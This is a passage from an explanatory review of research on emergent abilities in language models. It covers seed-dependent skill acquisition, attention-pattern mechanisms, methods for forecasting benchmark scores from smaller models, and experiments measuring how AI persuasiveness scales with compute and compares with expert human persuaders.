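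When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing, because they failed to give a valid answer. At 10 percent, the models split into one cluster scoring near zero and another scoring 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, they all scored around chance or better. The split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on the answers. The researchers checked this split with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the nearest distribution with a single peak. The test gave p < 0.001, meaning that results with only one true peak would look this divided less than once in a thousand times. The models' overall loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump.

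All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better on the 10 percent mixture. This fits the idea that larger models succeed more reliably, but the larger models went through the training data five times and the smaller ones only twice, so the difference may not be due to size alone. The paper also reports 80 larger models in the main text but 20 in the appendix.

A more serious limit is that the two clusters differ mostly in whether models can answer in the required format, the same problem that held back Madaan and colleagues' models. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a model relearns a format, but it provides much less evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

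Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment comes closer to showing a difference in understanding. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front (correct in English), or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different answers on the test sentences, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Models with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent. Those with six were more consistent; most runs were right every time, but some applied the wrong rule every time.

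### What changes inside the network

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated how a model that has a skill differs from one that doesn't. A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the one it is working on. Each *attention head* gives every earlier token a weight, and this pattern of weights determines where the head gets its information.

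The researchers used the public Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size was trained with ten different random seeds, and 154 copies, or *checkpoints*, were saved during each run. The researchers tested four simple skills: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Each test consisted of a single example, and a model counted as having the skill if its first choice was the right token.

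Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, while all ten seeds at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied by seed. The probability a model assigned to the correct token, a smooth measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints. After the early part of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks.

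They then took the first checkpoint with the skill and the one just before it, gave both the same prompt, and copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. In the string-copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. So the earlier model already had most of what it needed for the task, but its heads were attending to the wrong tokens.

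This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but it doesn't offer a way to uncover abilities in advance because the researchers needed a later model that already had the skill. They also picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same example they used to show the recovery.

Their experiments with artificial data suggest why the learning is so abrupt. In one task, the model is given 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones, each of which depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. A model that uses only two of the right three bits does no better than guessing, so partly finding the pattern doesn't lower the loss. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the model found the pattern for another output bit. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the right positions, the model learned the task almost immediately.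 In a second task, longer inputs made the flat stretch longer, until the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025) analysed similar delays mathematically in a simplified model and found that shorter sequences and repetition in the data reduce them.

A sudden change of this kind can still be predictable. *Induction heads* are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what came after it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when they form:

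training steps = e^α × B^β × C^γ

Here B is the number of sequences the model sees per step and C is the length of each sequence. With average fitted values of −0.47 for β and −0.59 for γ, doubling B cuts the number of steps by about 28 percent and doubling C cuts it by about a third. The formula accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. But the researchers were fitting the timing of a known mechanism, which is easier than forecasting an ability that no model has yet shown.

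### From small models to large ones

Baherwani and colleagues say that their Pythia models all have fewer than a billion parameters and that the skills are elementary. They call it an "open question" whether the results extend to larger models and harder skills. Other experiments with repeated runs give some reason to expect less randomness.

Most of the runs that Baherwani and colleagues used came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which found that the seed made little difference to a model's accuracy on standard benchmarks. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both of 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked suddenly during training. Several basic skills also seem to form at around the same stage of training, whatever the model's size or seed.

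These findings conflict less with Baherwani and colleagues' than they seem to. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared answers from models trained from different random seeds, question by question, on two science tests. They found only moderate agreement, about halfway between chance and perfect, so models with nearly the same total score got different questions right. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that one model could learn different examples of the same task at different times. A smooth benchmark score, like a smooth overall loss, therefore gives a regulator limited assurance about any one ability.

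Madaan and colleagues' ten models, with 7 billion parameters each, are closer to the size of models in practical use. Their scores typically differed by less than one percentage point on most benchmarks, and the researchers reported no split into clusters. But these runs were poorly suited to finding one, because all ten were trained on the data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Even if one run in ten turned out differently on average, a set of ten would include no such run about a third of the time. Training also stopped at 210 billion tokens, while the larger model's jump on MMLU came at about 800 billion, so the ten runs never reached the stage at which a split on that test was most likely.

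For any one skill, luck probably matters less as models grow. All ten of the largest Pythia models could copy a string, and nobody expects a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to fail at that. It is less clear how much luck matters for skills at the edge of what a frontier model can do, and for those there is usually only one training run to examine. A hard task such as breaking into a computer network also draws on many smaller skills. A model that lacks one may be able to use another instead, which would reduce the effect of luck, or the missing skill may block the whole task. Fine-tuning can also supply something that pretraining missed. The experiments make it plausible that chance affects which abilities a frontier model has, but a regulator can't tell from them how large the effect is.

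### One model of each size

A regulator who sees only one model of each size must first rule out random variation between attempts at the same test. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between attempts, mostly on mathematics tests with only 30 or 40 questions. The regulator can address this with little effort by using more questions and averaging repeated attempts.

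Luck in training is harder to deal with, because a test of one model may not apply to others of the same size. A careful test of a finished model is still valid for that model, since its weights no longer change. But if a single training run fails to produce an ability, a regulator can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only that more than 95 percent of such runs would produce it. If ten runs all failed to produce it, that limit would fall to about 26 percent. So it would be unwise to exempt all models below a certain size because one of them proved harmless. A company that repeats a training run with a new seed also has a new model, which needs its own test.

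A jump from one size to the next could mean either that the larger model has crossed a real threshold or that the smaller one had an unlucky training run. Repeated runs of the smaller model would distinguish the two, but for the largest models this takes too much compute. It is feasible for small models, since a hundred runs that each use a ten-thousandth of the main run's compute add up to 1 percent of it. The developer should report the share of runs that succeed and the best result, as well as the average, because in Zhao and colleagues' addition task the first successes came long before most runs succeeded. Below the minimum capacity, however, every seed fails, so even a thousand failures provide no evidence about a larger model.

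*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, warns that testing checkpoints during training gives limited assurance about the final model if a little more training can add a new capability. In the Pythia runs, a skill could be missing from one checkpoint and present in the next. The review adds that behaviour can change suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually, so inspecting the network might give some warning in those cases. Baherwani and colleagues' results are discouraging on this point, because the attention patterns they studied changed in the same interval as the behaviour.

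## Predicting a capability from smaller models

A forecast made before a model is trained would give the earliest warning of a new ability. Forecasts of test scores have been far less reliable than forecasts of loss, especially for tests that every small model fails. Abilities are most likely to appear without warning on those tests.

### What makes loss predictable

Loss is easier to forecast than a benchmark score, partly because it is an average over a large amount of text and partly because training reduces it directly. A benchmark score depends on a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and often on only one or two tokens in each.

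Loss forecasts still take work. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million. The law had the usual form

loss = L∞ + a / N^α + b / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, L∞ is the floor on the loss, and the other letters are constants. At each size, the researchers tried many random combinations of training settings and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a developer who tunes the small models carelessly may mistake a well-tuned large model for a jump.

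The researchers also repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 training runs. The fitted laws agreed near the sizes tested but diverged at larger ones, mainly because their estimates of the floor varied. A loss forecast is therefore much more reliable one order of magnitude ahead than three orders ahead.

### From a likely answer to a correct one

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not give the score on a multiple-choice test. A year after the Stanford paper on scoring rules, its lead author and a new group looked for the point at which predictability breaks down. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the stages of marking:

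1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert the logarithm into the probability itself.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right answer's share among them.
4. Turn the shares into a mark, using either all-or-nothing accuracy or the Brier score.

At each stage, the researchers calculated the correlation between training compute and the score on each question across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that every increase in compute brought a higher score, and 0 means no relation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage made no difference, because it leaves the models in the same order. At the third stage, which takes the wrong options into account,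 the share fell to about 40 percent. It stayed at about that level with the Brier score and fell further with accuracy.

An invented question with four options shows how this happens:

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Probabilities of the wrong options | Right answer's share | Brier score (lower is better) | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 | 50% | 0.36 | 1 |
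| Medium | 0.20 | 0.24, 0.03, 0.03 | 40% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 50% | 0.34 | 1 |

The probability of the right answer doubles at each step, so the loss on that answer falls by 0.69 each time. But the medium model gives one wrong option an even higher probability, so it gets the question wrong. Its Brier score also gets worse, because that score also depends on how probability is split among the options.

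In the real models, the probabilities of the right and wrong options usually rose together, but very unevenly. Models that gave the right answer the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they gave the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these differences don't cancel out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. A forecaster would need to fit a trend for every wrong option on every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether this can be done.

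Part of the final drop, from Brier score to accuracy, occurs because accuracy marks each answer as simply right or wrong. Even if the fifth of the models trained with the most compute all answer a question correctly and the rest all get it wrong, the rank correlation with compute is only 0.69. This can't explain the larger drop from 90 to 40 percent, which comes before any right-or-wrong marking. Correlations among existing models also don't measure how wrong a forecast would be, so the experiment identifies a cause of bad forecasts but not how large the errors would be.

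The result limits how useful the earlier Stanford paper is to a regulator. In that paper, LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. But a score can change smoothly and still rise and fall in a way that nobody can extrapolate.

### How many tasks follow a trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often the scores on a test follow an extendable trend. They went back to 46 tasks from a study by Samir Gadre and others, which included well-known benchmarks. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a curve of the form

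score = a × exp(c × x) + b

where x measures the model's error on a held-out text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, met this standard. On the rest, scores fell as the models improved, rose and fell by turns, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

The researchers sorted the tasks by the shape of their plots, and the main text gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit. They also counted a steep climb as a failure because S-shaped curves are hard to extrapolate. The 39 percent figure therefore applies only to one set of models and tasks, judged by a fairly demanding rule. In the 2026 paper, Lourie and his new co-authors cite it as a low figure, writing that "as little as 39%" of tasks scale reliably.

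The experimental setup can change whether a task's scores follow a trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study that trained models on some of the same text, and three of them behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together. The choice of held-out text could reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but slower when they measured it on computer code.

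These reversals come partly from comparing models with different training data. Models trained on the same data tend to have equal ability when their loss is equal, as Du and colleagues' models did. Lourie and colleagues rely on this in their 2026 experiments. They checked it on a few easy tests with two network designs, and models with the same loss got similar scores whichever design they had. They conclude that a researcher who only wants to build a better model can work with loss alone, without knowing which abilities a given loss will bring. A regulator does need to know which abilities to expect, and a new generation of models usually comes with new training data.

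### Fine-tuning to bring the onset forward

If every available model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend to larger models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes how fine-tuning can create one. When models were fine-tuned on examples of the task, scores began to rise at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in weaker models, than when models were only given a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, scores began to rise in even weaker models.

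They described the score on a task with a line that is flat and then bends:

score = A × max(onset − loss, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the bend, and the onset is the loss at which the ability appears. The onset depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

onset = k × (log n)^α + c

The researchers fine-tuned small models on several amounts of data and fitted all the constants together. They then reduced n to the handful of examples in a prompt to forecast the onset in models that had not been fine-tuned.

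They tested the formula by fitting it to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the public OpenLLaMA family, which had made almost no progress on any of four benchmarks. They measured the true onsets in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss, the standard they had set for success. They then withheld the better checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, it gave a correct forecast from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the capability to appear (factors of 4.3 and 3.9). On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the factors were only 1.9 and 2.3.

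An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss could mean a large error in model size. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, Meta's LLaMA 2 models solve almost nothing, even with 70 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues forecast that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they convert to a size of 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. If 0.15 corresponds to a nearly fivefold increase in size, an error of 0.1 could make the predicted size wrong by a factor of two or three. No larger LLaMA 2 model exists to check the forecast. The method also predicts only when scores will rise above chance, not how far they will rise afterwards, which a safety decision depends on.

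It is unclear whether fine-tuning speeds up a real change in the model or brings out an ability it already had. If the model already had the ability, the fine-tuned score reflects a current capability, because anyone with access to the weights could fine-tune it the same way.

### Shared skills across public models

Another remedy is to fill the gaps between model sizes with other developers' models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. The families turn compute into ability at very different rates, so their training compute isn't comparable, but models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others. The paper used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account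 for most of the differences between models. A single combination, interpreted as a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Adding one for reasoning and one for programming brought this to about 97 percent. Within each family, the measure of general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

To predict accuracy on a new task, they put the three factors S1, S2 and S3 into an S-shaped curve:

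accuracy = σ(β1 × S1 + β2 × S2 + β3 × S3 + α)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants. The researchers chose four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and tested it on the 30 models above that limit. For the two arithmetic tasks, they used a quarter of that limit, because too many models below the full limit were already close to perfect. With dozens of models instead of a handful, the jumps became steep but continuous curves, and models only slightly better than chance were enough to predict where the curves would rise.

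They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before testing them, which is rare in this literature. By September they had results from 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and they report that the predictions held.

The method can also predict some gains that come from how a model is used rather than from the model itself. Ruan and colleagues used results from weak models to predict how much writing out the reasoning would raise stronger models' scores on GSM8K. The gain grew as the models improved, so testing this technique only on weak models would understate its later effect.

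However, the prediction for a strong model starts from that model's own scores on the eight standard benchmarks. The experiments therefore show that cheap tests of a finished model can replace some more expensive ones. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, a developer would first have to project its three factors from planned compute, which adds error. If no public model has begun to do the task, the data can't determine the curve's position.

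### Hinted scaling laws

The most ambitious method makes the test easier instead of making the model better. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give each model a measured amount of help. The *hint level*, H, is zero for the original test and rises with the amount of help. They tried three kinds:

- *Truncation* puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and H is the fraction shown.
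- *Masking* shows the solution with random words blanked out, and H is the fraction left visible.
- *Logit mixing* brings in a stronger model as a teacher. Before each token, the software adds H times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to the tested model's own scores.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that a model could not simply copy it.

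The main test used Delphi, a family of public models built for scaling research. Delphi has twelve levels of training compute, from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, with three random seeds at every level except the highest. Without hints, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP scores 2 percent or less on GSM8K, and scores stay flat as compute increases. When the models can see half the words in a solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scores more than 7 percent, and scores rise with compute.

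More help and more compute turned out to have similar effects. The researchers therefore fitted a *joint law* to both:

accuracy = max(F, B + (T − B) × σ(β1 × C + β2 × H + β3))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. T is the highest accuracy the curve can reach and B the lowest. F is a floor that keeps the prediction flat until the ability appears. The sum inside the brackets is the important part because it determines how much compute a given amount of help can replace. Suppose β1 is 1.5 and β2 is 6 (invented values). Raising H from 0 to 0.5 then adds 3 to the sum, the same as a hundredfold increase in compute. A 10^20 FLOP model given half of the solution would score as well as a 10^22 FLOP model working alone. By giving small models increasing amounts of help, the researchers can trace the curve that larger models will follow without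 help. They then forecast a larger model's accuracy by setting H to zero and C to the logarithm of that model's compute.

The best result came from logit mixing, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and the worked solution in the teacher's prompt. The researchers fitted the joint law to Delphi models with at most 10^20 FLOP, and their forecast for the 10^23 FLOP model, which scores 25.9 percent on GSM8K, was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

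A figure caption in the same paper describes the ordinary curve as overshooting. The caption seems to refer to a different fit, which used only the three smallest models, with 5,600 times less compute than the largest. Both errors occur because scores near zero hardly constrain the steepness of the curve, so the forecast can be too low or too high. For the Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100 percent, but it scored 12 percent. A regulator can't fix such forecasts by adding a safety margin, because the direction of the error isn't known in advance.

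Hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 to 4.3 points across Delphi and four families of finished chat models. The tests were GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. For the chat models, the researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking.

An easier test isn't automatically an informative one. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that hands over the final answer with probability H. Accuracy then equals

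H + (1 − H) × unaided accuracy

and every model with an unaided score of zero scores exactly H. Such a hint can't tell a model on the verge of solving the problems from one that is nowhere near. Useful hints leave some of the work undone, so that better models get more out of them.

The researchers also tried forecasting the loss, which measures how well a model predicts the text of the solutions, and converting it into accuracy. When they fitted this method to the small models alone, it predicted almost no improvement in accuracy at larger sizes and was off by 16 to 24 points. The small models all scored near zero, so their results didn't show how to convert loss into accuracy.

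Forecasting from a thousandth of the compute is a big advance on Snell and colleagues' factor of four, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The large Delphi model already existed, and the researchers chose the form of the joint law after seeing results from the whole family. Chance variation between training runs also matters. Across nine selections of small models, the average error with logit mixing was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 when the researchers used one training run per size. On Delphi, masking's forecasts were too low and truncation's were too high when the target was more than ten times beyond the data. Their average was accurate partly because the errors offset each other, which may not happen on the next test.

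### Agent tasks and dangerous abilities

All these methods forecast the score on a test that somebody has already built and can mark. Fine-tuning and hints also work best with a family of models trained in the same way. A large developer usually has smaller versions of its next model, but an outside evaluator may have only the finished one. The two simpler kinds of hint also need a correct, readable solution to each problem, which will be harder to obtain as the problems get harder.

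For *agents*, meaning models that use tools over many steps, the evidence is mostly indirect. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well on tasks that combine many skills. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks to predict overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. Programming skill counted heavily in these predictions. The predictions for the strongest models were accurate, but they covered only two such models on AgentBench (GPT-4 and Claude 2) and one on AgentBoard (GPT-4).

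*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach close to hinting. A model fresh from pretraining often can't issue a properly formatted command to a tool, so it fails every agent task whatever its potential. The paper instead assesses these raw models using records of successful runs by finished agents. Across ten pairs of public models, each a raw model and its finished version, all three scoring methods ranked the raw models in nearly the same order as the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. This helps a developer choose which model to train further, but it doesn't predict what score that model will reach, and it requires an agent that has already done the tasks.

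*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to forecasting a dangerous ability. It compares six forecasting methods on 38 public models, then forecasts agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (a cybersecurity test) and RE-Bench (a test of AI research engineering). But its forecasts extend the trend in scores by release date and don't start from smaller models. For the start of 2026, it predicts 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified for general agents with little elicitation and 87 percent for the best agents. This 33-point difference is larger than the typical error of the ordinary scaling laws that hints improve on, so a forecast for an agent means little unless it specifies the elicitation.

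None of these studies uses small models that fail at a dangerous task to forecast when larger ones will succeed. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that evaluators could give an agent a hint by replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish it, but they did not test this idea or run any tests on safety. Applying these methods to cyberweapons would also be difficult, because giving hints would require a working attack, and using Snell and colleagues' method would require training a model to produce one. Persuasion presents a different obstacle, because there is no reference solution for changing a person's mind.

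## Whether persuasion jumps with scale

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking participants in an experiment how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants, chosen at random, first read a persuasive message or talk to a persuasive chatbot, and the rest, the control group, do neither. The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups' average answers at the end. If the first group averages 60 and the control group 52, the effect is 8 percentage points. That could mean everyone moved by 8 points, or one person in ten moved by 80. A few experiments measure behaviour instead, such as how much of a bonus participants give to charity.

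The measurement scale records small shifts, so it can't create an artificial jump the way exact-match scoring does. If persuasion really does jump at some model size, these experiments should show it.

### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same 10,000 examples so that later training wouldn't distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models of early 2024. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues. The 25,982 American adults who took part each read one message or none.

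A model of average size in the sample (37.9 billion parameters) moved readers by 5.77 points. The effect grew by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count).

The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), described this straight line on a logarithmic axis as a scaling law. For the published version, the researchers also tried other curves. The best fit was S-shaped, nearly flat for tiny models, then steep, then flat again. Extended beyond the data, it predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, the size they assumed for the two commercial models. A power law would allow gains of perhaps 5 points at 30 trillion. The S-curve predicted the persuasiveness of models left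 out of the fit only slightly better than the power law did (average errors of 1.40 and 1.51), and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Persuasiveness therefore probably levels off with scale, but this is not established.

The steep part of the S-curve is the nearest thing to emergence in these data. The researchers gave each message up to three points, for being readable, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. They estimated that models averaging 2 or less were entirely unpersuasive, and persuasiveness climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasion. They warn that the score may only be a proxy for something they didn't measure. But it makes sense that a message has no effect until it is coherent, and models passed that threshold long ago. Those with 7 to 13 billion parameters were already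 about as persuasive as the two commercial models, which had perfect scores.

### Conversations

A 200-word message gives a model little room to persuade, so Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to a chatbot about politics. Their three experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o, and 52 percent more persuasive with its larger successor, GPT-4.5. In a smaller project, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

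The analysis of scale covered seventeen of the models, which spanned more than four orders of magnitude in training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The open models, which had all received the same chat training, gave a similar slope of 1.83 points. Models that had received different companies' *post-training*, the training that follows pretraining, showed no reliable trend (0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85), because differences in post-training can hide the effect of size.

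Hackenburg and colleagues also tested directly for a bend or a jump. They fitted a straight line and a flexible curve to the models' effects, then compared how well each predicted the effects of models left out of the fit. The flexible curve did no better than the line, whether they used all the models or either group alone. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a modest bend, and the compute figures for the commercial models are estimates by outsiders, but a jump like GPT-3's on three-digit addition would have been hard to miss.

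Other changes moved persuasion more than scale did:

| Change | Points added | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | 10.6 (2025 frontier models) |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
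| Personalising the argument | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The second row compares the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which outsiders believe to be equal in scale. On the fitted line, achieving the same gain in persuasion through scale alone would take about 160 times the compute. Someone who followed only the product would have seen persuasion rise abruptly within eight months.

The *reward model* in the third and fourth rows was a second AI model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. By outside estimates, GPT-4o had used around 50 times as much compute, so a compute threshold set to catch it would have missed the Llama model.

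Personalisation is the factor people worry about most, but it had the smallest effect. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no statistically detectable benefit when GPT-4 tailored single messages to their readers. The far larger conversation experiments did detect a benefit, but it was no more than 1 point for any method of personalisation. A model that combined all the most persuasive settings reached 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

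### Passing the human level

Even if persuasiveness rises smoothly with scale, it can pass an important threshold, such as the level of professional persuaders. Suppose that a model trained with 10^23 FLOP moves people by 6 points, that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.6, and that professionals manage 8. The model at 10^24 FLOP would still fall short, at 7.6 points, and the one at 10^25 would beat the professionals, at 9.2. A test that records only whether a model beats professionals would change from no to yes between those two models, despite the steady improvement. The change would matter because a campaign could then replace its staff with software instead of just helping them. It would also be much easier to foresee than a true jump, because it could be extrapolated from the first two models' scores.

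*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared AI models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. These experts included winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and had instructions to argue from information. The participants whom the experts and models tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a person, and the control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

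In the experiments with the debaters, AI moved people by 13.9 points on average. In a separate experiment, canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, and AI beat them by 5.9 points. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. They also ran a version of the AI limited to roughly a debater's speed and message length.

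| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted version, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was. So these models outperformed the experts largely by supplying more material in the time available. This can't fully explain how AI became this persuasive, since tiny models also write fast and persuade nobody, but it is a much less mysterious advantage than a new ability to manipulate people.

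In the last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence.

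It isn't clear when AI passed the experts, because nobody has compared one group of experts with a series of models from small to large. In the 2024 experiment on single messages, no model did significantly better than ten human-written messages that earlier research had found persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models persuade better than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier work found no clear difference between older models and advertisements. Each study used a different human standard, and such standards can change, as when coaching alone cut the debaters' deficit from 6.0 points to 4.1.

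The 2026 results allow a rough check on the earlier trend. In 2025, frontier models averaged 10.6 points across all kinds of prompt, and telling a model to argue from facts added about 2 points. The total is nearly 13 points, compared with 13.9 for the newer models, which were all told to argue from facts. The difference of about one point is too small to suggest a sudden leap in persuasion, and it means little because the issues and control groups differed.

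The evidence therefore counts against a sudden jump in average attitude change, at least above the size where models become coherent. But all the large studies of scale come from one overlapping group of researchers, and all of them report averages, which could miss a sudden increase in how much models persuade a few susceptible people. If a new model could shift one person in a hundred by 80 points and had no extra effect on anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.8 points.

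### Fading, paid listeners and false claims

Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 conversation experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. These figures are for a single conversation. Talking to a chatbot every day might renew the effect before it fades, but the experiments didn't test that.

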